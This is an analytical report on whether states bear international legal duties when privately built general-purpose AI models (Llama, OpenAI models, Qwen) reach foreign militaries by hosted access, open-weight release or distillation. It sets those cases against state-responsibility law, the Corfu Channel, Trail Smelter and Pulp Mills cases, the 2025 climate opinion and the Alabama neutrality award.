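# State duties over privately built general-purpose AI models used by foreign militaries

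## How general-purpose AI models reach foreign militaries

A general-purpose AI model is trained for many tasks and not designed for a particular military or civilian use. Private companies build the best-known ones, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and sell or publish them for ordinary work such as writing, translation and programming. Armed forces also use them, including some from countries other than the company's own. If a foreign force carries out an unlawful attack with a model's help, the state it belongs to is responsible. International law has not settled whether the state where the company operates also had a legal duty to keep the model from contributing.

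The relevant rules predate general-purpose AI models. They include the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, and rules on a state's duties over private conduct on its territory, neutrality in war, the arms trade, and the prevention of genocide. How these rules apply depends a good deal on how the foreign military got the model, because that largely determines who can see how the military uses it and who, if anyone, can take it away.

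### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It computes each prediction using its weights, which are numbers learned in training. Llama 2 13B, which Meta published in 2023, has about 13 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, while everyone else has to send each question to a server that somebody else controls. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, distinguishes open models, whose developers release the weights, from closed models, which customers can reach only through an interface that the developer provides or approves. Most models called open are open only in this limited sense, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

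Training a leading model from scratch takes enormous computing power, but adapting a finished one takes far less. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one field, which adjusts the model's weights to suit that field's vocabulary and the kind of answers it needs. Low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, which has about 26 million entries, the correction could be the product of two narrow tables, 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, so the developer trains only about 82,000 new numbers. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, traces the technique through Chinese military writing and describes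 it as crucial to fitting Llama to military terms and coded signals at little cost.

This cheapness is what makes the models awkward for law and diplomacy. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that a language model for customer support can do intelligence analysis, and that one for medical diagnosis can help with triage on a battlefield. An outside government therefore learns little about a rival's intentions from the fact that the rival has such a model. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, are more specific about where the military demand lies. In their view the policy debate fixed on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and neglected intelligence, surveillance and the search for targets, where militaries were already deploying AI. (Both papers use the term "foundation model" for roughly what is here a general-purpose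 model.)

### The states involved and the rules on attack

Several states can be connected to the same model in different ways. The home state is where the company that builds the model is established. The host state is where the servers that run the model or store the military's data are located. The user state is the one whose armed forces use the model. When the Israeli military buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft, the United States is the home state and Israel is the user state. The host state is harder to identify, and there may be more than one. Microsoft has server farms outside Tel Aviv, but Microsoft (2025) also found evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used its storage capacity in the Netherlands. If a military downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, there is no foreign host state.

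International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, determines whether an attack is unlawful. The standard wording of the three rules that matter most here is in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

- **Distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
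- **Proportionality** forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions** oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be a military one or the harm would be excessive.

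The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept the core of these rules as customary law, which is binding because states generally follow it and believe they are legally obliged to.

A model can contribute to breaches of any of the three main rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) on attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. A mistranslated phone call may lead a military to mistake a civilian for a fighter, and a bad estimate of who is inside a building distorts the judgement of proportionality. A large volume of model-suggested targets leaves officers less time to verify each one. But IHL judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an error is not necessarily a violation. An attack that kills the wrong people may be lawful if it followed every feasible check. An officer who approves a target on a model's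 output alone may breach the duty to verify, even if the output was correct. Evidence that a military used a model, or that the model made mistakes, is therefore not enough to show that the model contributed to an unlawful attack.

### Hosted access: the Israeli military, Microsoft and OpenAI

Under hosted access, the model stays on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and the customer pays to send it requests. The provider can, at least in principle, log those requests. It can also end the service, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions.

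The best-documented wartime case is the Israeli military's use of OpenAI's models, which it bought through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A February 2025 investigation by the Associated Press (AP), *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), drew on internal company data and documents and on interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. It found that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes in July 2024. OpenAI told AP that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. Around the beginning of 2024, OpenAI had changed its terms of use, which until then barred military use, to allow some "national security use cases".

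The Israeli military uses Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, according to an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems. Analysts then search the text, for instance for people giving one another directions. They can cross-check what they find with the military's own targeting systems to pinpoint a location. Two well-known targeting systems are Gospel, which suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender, which ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. Khlaaf and colleagues note that neither is a foundation model. On this account, the American models are used to prepare material for targeting, while other systems and officers select the targets.

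One intelligence officer told AP that he knew of targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, sometimes makes up text that nobody spoke. This evidence does not link Whisper to the targeting mistakes, because the officer did not name the translation tool and the company data that AP reviewed did not show which OpenAI models the military used.

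The Israeli military replied that its analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, then examine those targets independently with high-ranking officers to meet international law. It said the tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation behind a target. *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, the Irish Examiner's longer version of the AP text, includes a less reassuring account from Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military. He said that reviewing a single airstrike used to take a team of up to 20 people a day or more, and that with AI systems the military was approving hundreds of strikes a week. He also thought some people would be afraid to go against the machine. If that is right, the review the military cites in its defence is weaker than its description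 suggests, and the legal problem would be compliance with the rule on precautions.

AP also tried to trace AI's part in a November 2023 strike in which an Israeli aircraft hit a car in southern Lebanon, killing three girls, aged 10 to 14, and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to AP that it was a mistake. An intelligence officer said that AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the previous three years, and that in this case it had probably pinpointed a residence before humans decided to strike; the error could have entered at any point. The military denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Nobody established whether "AI" here included an American general-purpose model or only the in-house systems.

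The investigation gives good evidence that one state's military used commercial models from another state in its targeting process during an active war, and some evidence, from one officer, that machine translation led to wrong targets. It does not connect a named model to a named attack, lawful or unlawful. Microsoft confirmed in May 2025 that it had sold AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war but, according to Fortune, said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. That statement is hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts if "target" includes transcribing a call that later leads to a strike, but both could be true if the word has a narrower meaning.

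### Open-weight release: ChatBIT

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. It cannot reverse the release, because copies are then on machines it does not know about. A foreign military can use the model without a contract with the developer, and without the developer or its home state knowing.

ChatBIT brought this route to public attention. Six Chinese researchers from three institutions described it in a 2024 paper. Two of the institutions are under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. According to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B for dialogue and question-answering in the military field, aiming to gather and process intelligence for operational decisions. They hoped later to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making.

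Meta's terms prohibit "military, warfare" and espionage uses, and a Meta director told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. But Meta had few means of enforcing the terms because the model weights were already public.

ChatBIT's quality is doubtful. The researchers added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of words and word fragments that such models learn from. Pineau had an interest in playing the matter down, and although her comparison is fair, fine-tuning needs much less data than the original training. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. In one example Cheung gives, ChatBIT correctly answered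 a question about the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. Such results show that a model has picked up a subject's vocabulary, but not whether a commander could safely rely on it to choose a target. The paper did not make clear whether ChatBIT had entered service.

Other Chinese work on Llama comes closer to combat. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence group, used Llama 2 to set the broad parameters for jamming an enemy's radar while a second program made quick adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 per cent. A science institute of Norinco, a Chinese arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to steer simulated troops in training exercises. Neither project went beyond simulation. ChatBIT and similar projects show that researchers who work for a foreign military can take an American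 model and rebuild it for military purposes without asking permission. None of these projects is recorded as having contributed to an attack, lawful or unlawful.

### Distillation: the Reuters review of Chinese military research

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without access to the teacher's weights. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, describes a civilian example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples, and could afterwards use what it had learnt without going back to OpenAI. The technique is common across the industry and not in itself illegal. The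 dispute between Washington and Beijing is over extraction without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

In the summer of 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, most of which Cheung had collected, and concluded that researchers linked to the Chinese military were widely using distillation. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the review. Its clearest case involves Unit 96941 of the Chinese army, whose researchers judged third-party models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) adds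 that the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Anthropic replied that it offers no commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for breaches of its policy. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original.

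Neither project concerns attacks, but two others in the review do. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defence Technology describes shrinking an image-processing model by distillation so that a drone can analyse live video and support targeting decisions even when its communications are cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not name an American model as the teacher in either case, and both models could have been distilled from Chinese models or the researchers' own. The review therefore shows that American models have helped Chinese military research and that Chinese targeting research uses distillation, but not that any Chinese targeting system was derived from an American model.

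Publication delays may partly explain the gap in the evidence. Cheung estimates that such work is published one to two years after it is done, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and show the minimum the Chinese military can do now. But Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, stresses in The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* that a student model acquires only selected capabilities of its teacher.

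A model's capabilities can also reach a foreign military indirectly, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a study of Chinese army tenders, found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and noted that DeepSeek and others had reportedly distilled American models. If the reports are correct, some American capability reaches the Chinese army inside a Chinese product. Accounts differ on how much distillation has contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.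 This route is the hardest for a home state to trace, because the company may see only a customer who asks a great many questions, and the foreign military ends up with a model that the company did not make.

### Chinese models abroad, and use by a company's own government

The United States is the home state in all these cases, but this reflects where the reporting has been done more than where the models come from. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their leading models. By Luong's account, total downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, overtook those of American models in August 2025. In late 2025 seven of the ten most downloaded models there were Chinese, and developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Airbnb runs customer service on Qwen, and one American venture capitalist guessed that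 80 per cent of US start-ups build on Chinese base models. Luong's figures concern commercial adoption, not military use, and users cannot be identified from download counts. Still, any military can obtain Qwen as easily as Chinese researchers obtained Llama, and China would then be the home state. If the United States has a duty over Llama under a rule that both states have accepted, China would have the same duty over Qwen.

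When a military uses a model built in its own country, the home state and the user state are the same. This is the case when the Pentagon uses an American model, and it would be the case if the Chinese army fielded a system built on DeepSeek. Besides the army's tenders for DeepSeek, BusinessWorld reports a patent filing by Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, that uses the model to improve the decisions of drone swarms against small, slow, low-flying targets. Attribution, the set of rules that decide whether an act counts legally as the act of a state, is straightforward in these cases because a state's armed forces are part of the state. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare already made each belligerent responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The state must itself obey distinction, proportionality and precautions, whoever built its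 software, and the question of whether it should have prevented someone else's attack does not arise.

When a foreign state uses a model in an attack, the company's home state has not itself attacked anyone. The company is not normally an organ of its home state, so its sales and releases do not count as that state's own acts. A claim against the home state must therefore rest on a rule that requires it to address the conduct of others, starting with the private company on its territory.

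## Due diligence: what a state owes for the conduct of private companies

The usual guide to when a state is legally responsible for a wrong is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treats much of their content as customary law, most recently in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. A company's sale or release of a model is normally not attributable to the state. A government's failure to regulate the company is easy to attribute, because parliaments and ministries are part of the state, but it is wrongful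 only if the state had an obligation to act.

### When a company's act is the state's act

International law does not generally treat the conduct of a country's companies as the country's own. The Commission explains that this is partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the independence of people who act on their own account. Articles 5, 8 and 11 contain the exceptions that could matter for an AI company.

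Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. Training a model and selling access to it are commercial activities like the ticket sales, so Article 5 does not make them acts of the state. A government permit to export the model would not change this, because Article 5 requires a law that specifically confers public authority, not one that merely allows an activity.

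Article 8 covers conduct that a company carries out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Those instructions, or that direction or control, must relate to the particular conduct in question. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ found that the United States had heavily subsidised the contras, a rebel force, but did not attribute their violations of humanitarian law to it, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" for armed groups, but the Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding individual criminal guilt, not state responsibility.

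State ownership does not by itself make a company's conduct an act of the state either. The Commission cites a claim over property that a state-owned Iranian oil company had seized. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. By the same reasoning, defence contracts with OpenAI do not make OpenAI's other sales acts of the United States, and a Chinese state shareholding in a developer would not by itself make an open-weight release an act of China. If a company's home state instructed it to supply a model to an ally's armed forces, the supply would be an act of the home state. The ally's attack would not be, but Article 16 would govern whether the home state had aided or assisted the attack.

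Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it did attribute the continued occupation to Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. Verbal approval is not normally enough, so a minister who praises the worldwide success of the country's open models has not adopted what foreign armies do with them.

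The embassy case also shows how a state can be responsible without any of these exceptions. Iran was already in breach before Khomeini's decision because it had failed to protect the embassy. A committee of jurists gave the League of Nations similar advice after gunmen killed members of an international boundary commission on Greek territory in 1923. It said that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminal. The ICJ applied the same reasoning to companies in the climate opinion. Where a state has a duty to regulate private companies, its failure to do so is the wrongful conduct, so the companies' acts don't need to be attributed to it.

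### A standard that needs a rule

International lawyers judge a state's failure to prevent harm by the standard of due diligence. Under the formula in the ICJ's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm so far as possible. If it does so and the harm happens anyway, it is not responsible.

The due diligence standard works much like reasonable care in domestic negligence law, where a careless person is liable only to someone to whom they owed a duty of care. A state is likewise responsible for carelessness only under a primary rule, meaning a rule that says what the state must or must not do. The Commission insists that a state cannot breach an international obligation "in the abstract". The primary rule also determines how much care is due, whether the state must have known of the danger, and whether anyone must have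 suffered damage.

Governments and lawyers often describe due diligence inconsistently. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter on due diligence and AI, notes that Finland, France and the Netherlands have called due diligence both a principle and an obligation in their statements on cyber operations. The chapter treats it as a standard that appears in a "patchwork" of separate duties, such as those to prevent genocide and marine pollution. Two of these duties apply generally. One comes from the Corfu Channel case, and the other, the no-harm principle, comes from disputes over pollution. If either covers AI models, a special rule on model exports may be unnecessary.

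### Knowledge: the Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949) reports 44 sailors killed and 42 injured. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines, or of conniving with Yugoslavia to lay them, but could prove neither. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) attributes the mines to "persons unknown". The judges nevertheless held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because it had known about the minefield and had not warned approaching ships. They based this partly on every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

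Britain had no direct evidence of what Albania knew. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely because Albania controlled the waters, and it left the burden of proof on Britain. But because a state's control of its territory also keeps outsiders away from the evidence, the Court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, provided that the facts pointed together to a single conclusion. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines. According to a case note by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the Court found that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

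The judgment contains, in simple form, most of what later courts look for. Albania controlled the place, knew of the danger and did not use an easy means of reducing it. It is less clear how much Albania had to know. The Commission summarises the judgment as saying that Albania "knew, or must have known", which means that the Court inferred actual knowledge from the circumstances. Coco and Dias say the rule covers acts that a state knows or *should* know about. This test is wider because it also covers a government that did not know because it never looked.

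For AI models, there is a considerable difference between what a state knew and what it should have known. After the Associated Press investigation of February 2025, the US government could hardly deny knowing that the Israeli military used American commercial models to process intelligence for targeting. But if American officials first learnt of ChatBIT from the Chinese researchers' own paper, they did not know of it in the Corfu sense, and a claimant would have to argue that a careful government would have been watching for such projects.

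Another question is what exactly a state must know. In Corfu Channel, knowing about the mines meant knowing about the danger, because a minefield in a shipping lane endangers every ship that passes. A translation model is not dangerous in the same way, so a government may know that a foreign army uses one and have no good reason to expect it to contribute to an unlawful attack. The case would be much closer to Corfu Channel if there were reports of repeated unlawful strikes and evidence that the model helps select targets.

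### Regulation: the smelter, the pulp mills and the seabed

Corfu concerned an emergency and a warning, but the duty to regulate companies developed mostly in environmental disputes, beginning with a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land in the US state of Washington. In 1941 the arbitral tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory or the people and property there, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Because a private company owned the smelter, the relevant part of the rule for Canada was the ban on permitting such use. The award is a somewhat weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage, and the holding was about fumes.

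In Pulp Mills (2010), the ICJ gave more detail on what regulation involves. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on their shared river. The Court held that diligence requires both appropriate rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the climate lawyer Harro van Asselt, highlights the words that follow, which require the state also to exercise control over private operators, for instance by monitoring them. The Court added that a state has not been diligent if it failed to assess the likely cross-border effects of a risky project. Uruguay lost only on procedure, for failing to inform Argentina before authorising the mills. The Court did not find that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution.

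Private companies may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state that has joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sponsors them. In its 2011 seabed opinion, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that the sponsor must do its best to make the company comply, but is not automatically liable when the company breaks the rules. The sponsor needs laws and administrative measures for this purpose, and a contract with the company is not enough. It also may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks".

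Meta's ban on military use and Anthropic's refusal to offer commercial access in China are private terms that the companies wrote themselves. If a home state had a duty over these models and relied on the terms alone, it would be in much the same position as a sponsoring state that relied on its contract. The comparison is limited because no state has vouched for OpenAI or Alibaba the way a sponsoring state vouches for a named company, under a treaty that specifies what the company must do. No treaty lists what the makers of general-purpose models owe to people in a foreign war.

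### The climate opinion of 2025

The ICJ's climate opinion gives the fullest account of due diligence so far. The UN General Assembly had asked the court what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions and what follows if they fail. The opinion was unanimous, and although it is not binding, courts and governments will treat it as strong evidence of the law. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread".

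The Court broke the standard into elements. The right-hand column below gives each element's closest counterpart for a general-purpose model, assuming some primary rule requires the home state to act.

| Element | What the Court expects of states on climate | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | Laws, procedures and enforcement that bind private operators | Rules on supply to foreign militaries, and checks that companies follow them |
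| Information | An active search for the science needed to judge the risk | Inquiry into which militaries use the model and for what |
| Rules and standards | Attention to current standards, binding or not | IHL, and any standards that states agree on for military AI |
| Capabilities | More from states with more money and expertise | More from the United States and China than from a small state with one start-up |
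| Precaution | Action before the science is certain | Action on credible signs of misuse, before proof that the model contributed to an attack |
| Risk assessment | Advance study of significant projects, including their downstream effects | Study of likely military uses before an open-weight release |
| Notification | Warning and consultation where other states are at risk | Contact with states that the model's use endangers |

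Due diligence requires more of a state when the harm is more probable and more serious. On climate, the Court called the standard "stringent" because the scientific evidence is so strong. The evidence on general-purpose models and unlawful attacks is much weaker than the decades of assessments by the UN's climate panel. But the possible harm is the death of civilians, and the home states of the leading models are among the best equipped to investigate. A court might therefore require them to investigate extensively and be more reluctant to require a ban.

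The Court also said that a state may commit a wrongful act by licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels. In these cases the state has approved the activity, not just failed to stop it. Foster infers that the same reasoning covers fossil fuel exports. Two of the judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, came close to this view in a joint declaration, observing that fossil fuels "are produced in order to be burned". They meant that a government deciding whether to allow drilling must consider the burning of the fuel, even if it happens in another country.

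This is the closest environmental law comes to addressing an exported model, but as van Asselt notes, the ICJ majority did not address what states owe for the conduct of their companies abroad. It could have followed the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which three weeks earlier had told states to make companies deal with climate effects along their whole chain of suppliers and customers, including emissions in other countries.

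### Is there a general duty to stop companies harming people abroad?

Those who think a general due diligence duty covers AI can point to the breadth of the Corfu principle. The Court spoke of every state and of the rights of other states, and it did not limit the duty to mines or the sea. In the Island of Palmas case of 1928, the arbitrator had similarly derived from a state's authority over its territory a duty to protect other states' rights there "in peace and in war". Coco and Dias add that the harmful act need not be a wrongful act of any state and may come from a private group. On their reading, the principle already covers AI. Their examples include foreign actors who exploit social media companies' recommendation algorithms to spread falsehoods about elections. Old rules ordinarily apply to new technology without a new treaty, and the ICJ has applied to the global climate a no-harm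 principle that was earlier applied to the fumes of a single smelter.

The restrictive reading starts from the narrower basis of each decision. Pulp Mills applied a treaty on the River Uruguay, and the seabed opinion applied the Convention on the Law of the Sea. In the climate opinion the Court relied on a customary duty to prevent significant harm *to the environment*, and it warned that it could not anticipate the law before lawmakers had made it. Foster reads the opinion as a step towards due diligence as a general regulatory standard, but she is describing how carefully states must perform the obligations they have, which does not give them new ones. In practice, if every state had to prevent all harm that its companies' products might do in foreign hands, the duty would cover lorries, steel and spreadsheet software, and states have never behaved as if they owed such a duty.

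States probably have a general duty of due diligence, but one too narrow to settle the case of AI models. By its own wording, the Corfu principle protects only the rights of states and applies only when someone uses a state's territory to violate them.

The first of these limits excludes some of the people most at risk. An unlawful strike on southern Lebanon violates Lebanon's rights as well as the rules that protect its civilians. When a government bombs villages in its own country during a civil war, it is harder to say which other state's rights the government has violated. A supporter of the wide reading could answer that states owe compliance with the basic rules of humanitarian law to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in that compliance. The ICJ has recognised obligations of this kind since 1970 but has not used them to extend the Corfu principle.

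Whether a state's territory has been used depends on how the military got the model. With hosted access, the military relies on servers in the home state, or in a host state such as the Netherlands, while it prepares its attacks, so the comparison with the Corfu Channel case is reasonable. The comparison is strained for an open-weight release, because nothing in the home state is used in the attack. Distillation falls between the two, because the foreign developer uses the company's servers, but perhaps only to collect training data years before a military system exists.

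### Harm that another state decides to inflict

Even on a generous reading, the environmental cases are also hard to apply to AI models because another government's decision comes between the model and the harm. At Trail, the wind carried a smelter's fumes across the border, and Canada could limit what came out of the chimney. A bomb falls because officers of another state decided to drop it, and those officers had their own legal duty to verify the target. Their government is the home state's legal equal and does not take its orders. The United States therefore cannot limit what a foreign commander does with a transcript, although it may be able to stop the supply of transcripts.

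The harm is also of a different type. The test in environmental law is whether damage is significant, which experts can measure. The death of civilians is always a grave harm, but the attack that caused it may have been lawful. A home state would have to judge whether another state's attacks were lawful, often without the intelligence behind them. It can make a rough judgment from the pattern of strikes and the findings of investigators, but it can rarely judge each strike individually.

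Some of this can be answered. The damage from fossil fuels also depends on other people's decisions, and the Court did not think that this excused the states that license their production. It added that the general rules of responsibility can apply when several states contribute to the same damage, and that a claimant may bring a claim against only one of them. The home state therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to the user state's guilt. But fuel is produced to be burnt and every tonne burnt adds to the harm, while most uses of a general-purpose model, including most military uses, harm nobody. The analogy with fossil fuels is stronger when a company adapts a model for selecting targets and sells it to an army with a record of unlawful strikes.

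Corfu is the stronger precedent on this point because someone had laid the mines deliberately. The Court held Albania responsible even though it did not know whether another state had laid them. A duty of diligence can therefore, in principle, cover harm that another state deliberately causes. But the case does not establish a duty to prevent such harm when the other state acts from its own territory, using something it bought or downloaded.

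### The argument in six premises

The case for a state duty over AI models can now be set out in full. It runs as follows.

1. The home state has jurisdiction over the company that builds the model.
2. A rule that binds the home state protects the victims, although they are abroad.
3. That rule covers harm that another state inflicts by its own decision.
4. The home state knew, or should have known, that the model was likely to contribute to unlawful attacks.
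5. The home state had means of preventing the contribution or making it less likely.
6. The home state did not take the measures that were reasonable in the circumstances.

If all six are true, the home state has breached its own obligation, even if others are also to blame. A claimant who wants compensation must also prove that the breach caused the damage, which would be difficult with the evidence now public.

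Every case from Trail to the climate opinion accepts that a state has jurisdiction to regulate companies on its territory and sometimes must do so. The courts have also settled that a state cannot plead a lack of legislation, because diligence includes passing it. Under Article 3 of the Commission's Articles, a state cannot plead its domestic law either, even its constitution. This matters in the United States, where software publishers have claimed free speech protection. The remaining question is factual, namely whether the state could do anything useful and whether it still could after the weights were public.

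The law on knowledge is only partly settled. A court may infer knowledge from circumstances, and some rules require a state to seek information, but whether "should have known" is enough depends on the primary rule. The law on reasonable measures is also only partly settled. The elements in the climate opinion give a court a workable starting list, but no court has yet applied it to software.

These cases leave open whether a state's duty extends to victims abroad and to harm by another state. Corfu supports a duty in both situations when the harmful act takes place on the state's own territory. For acts elsewhere, a claimant needs a primary rule made for war or mass violence. The oldest candidate is the law of neutrality, under which arbitrators in the Alabama case made Britain pay for failing to stop a private shipyard from supplying one side in the American Civil War.

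## Neutrality law: the Alabama award and private arms exports

The law of neutrality regulates relations between the states fighting a war, known as belligerents, and the states that stay out of it. A neutral state must not take part in the war or favour either side. The law took shape when states could go to war almost at will, and much of it concerns ships and ports because neutral merchants usually encountered foreign wars there.

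### The ship that left without guns

Britain proclaimed its neutrality in May 1861, a month after the American Civil War began. The Confederacy, the breakaway government of the southern states, had almost no navy, so its agents ordered ships from private British builders. The Laird shipyard at Birkenhead built one of them, later named the Alabama. American diplomats warned the British government about the ship during construction. It sailed without guns in July 1862 and met two other vessels from Britain, the Agrippina and the Bahama, near Terceira in the Azores, where its crew armed it. The Alabama took more than 60 American merchant ships before a US warship sank it off Cherbourg in June 1864.

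The United States demanded compensation. In the *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain* (1871), usually called the Treaty of Washington, the two governments referred the claims to five arbitrators and agreed on three rules for them to apply. A neutral government must:

- use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out, arming or equipping a ship in its jurisdiction if it has reasonable ground to believe that the ship is meant for war against a state with which it is at peace, and to stop such a ship from leaving if someone has specially adapted it there, "in whole or in part", for war;
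- not let a belligerent use its ports or waters as a base for naval operations, to renew or increase its military supplies, or to recruit;
- use due diligence in its ports and waters, and over everyone in its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these duties.

Britain stated in the treaty that it did not accept these rules as the law of 1862, and agreed only that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to follow them. Its lawyers still argued from the older law. In The London Gazette's *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel* (1872), they described the Alabama as a ship that British builders had made in the course of their trade and that could neither attack nor defend itself when it left. They maintained that a state that had not actively interfered in the war had no duty to a belligerent except to preserve its own neutrality. The maker of a general-purpose model could argue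 much the same today, since it also sells in the ordinary course of business and its product harms nobody when delivered.

Moore's *Alabama Claims Arbitration 1872* reprints in full the decision that the tribunal gave at Geneva in September 1872. The arbitrators held that a neutral government must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for a belligerent. All five found that Britain had failed to do so over the Alabama, including Britain's own appointee, Lord Chief Justice Sir Alexander Cockburn. Despite American warnings, the government took no effective measures in time, and it ordered the ship's detention too late for anyone to carry out the order. Its pursuit of the ship also failed. Officials in British colonies then let the Alabama into their ports several times, when they should have taken proceedings against it. Britain could not excuse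 itself by pleading that its laws gave it too little power to act. Nor could it rely on a court's acquittal of the Florida, another Confederate cruiser built at Liverpool.

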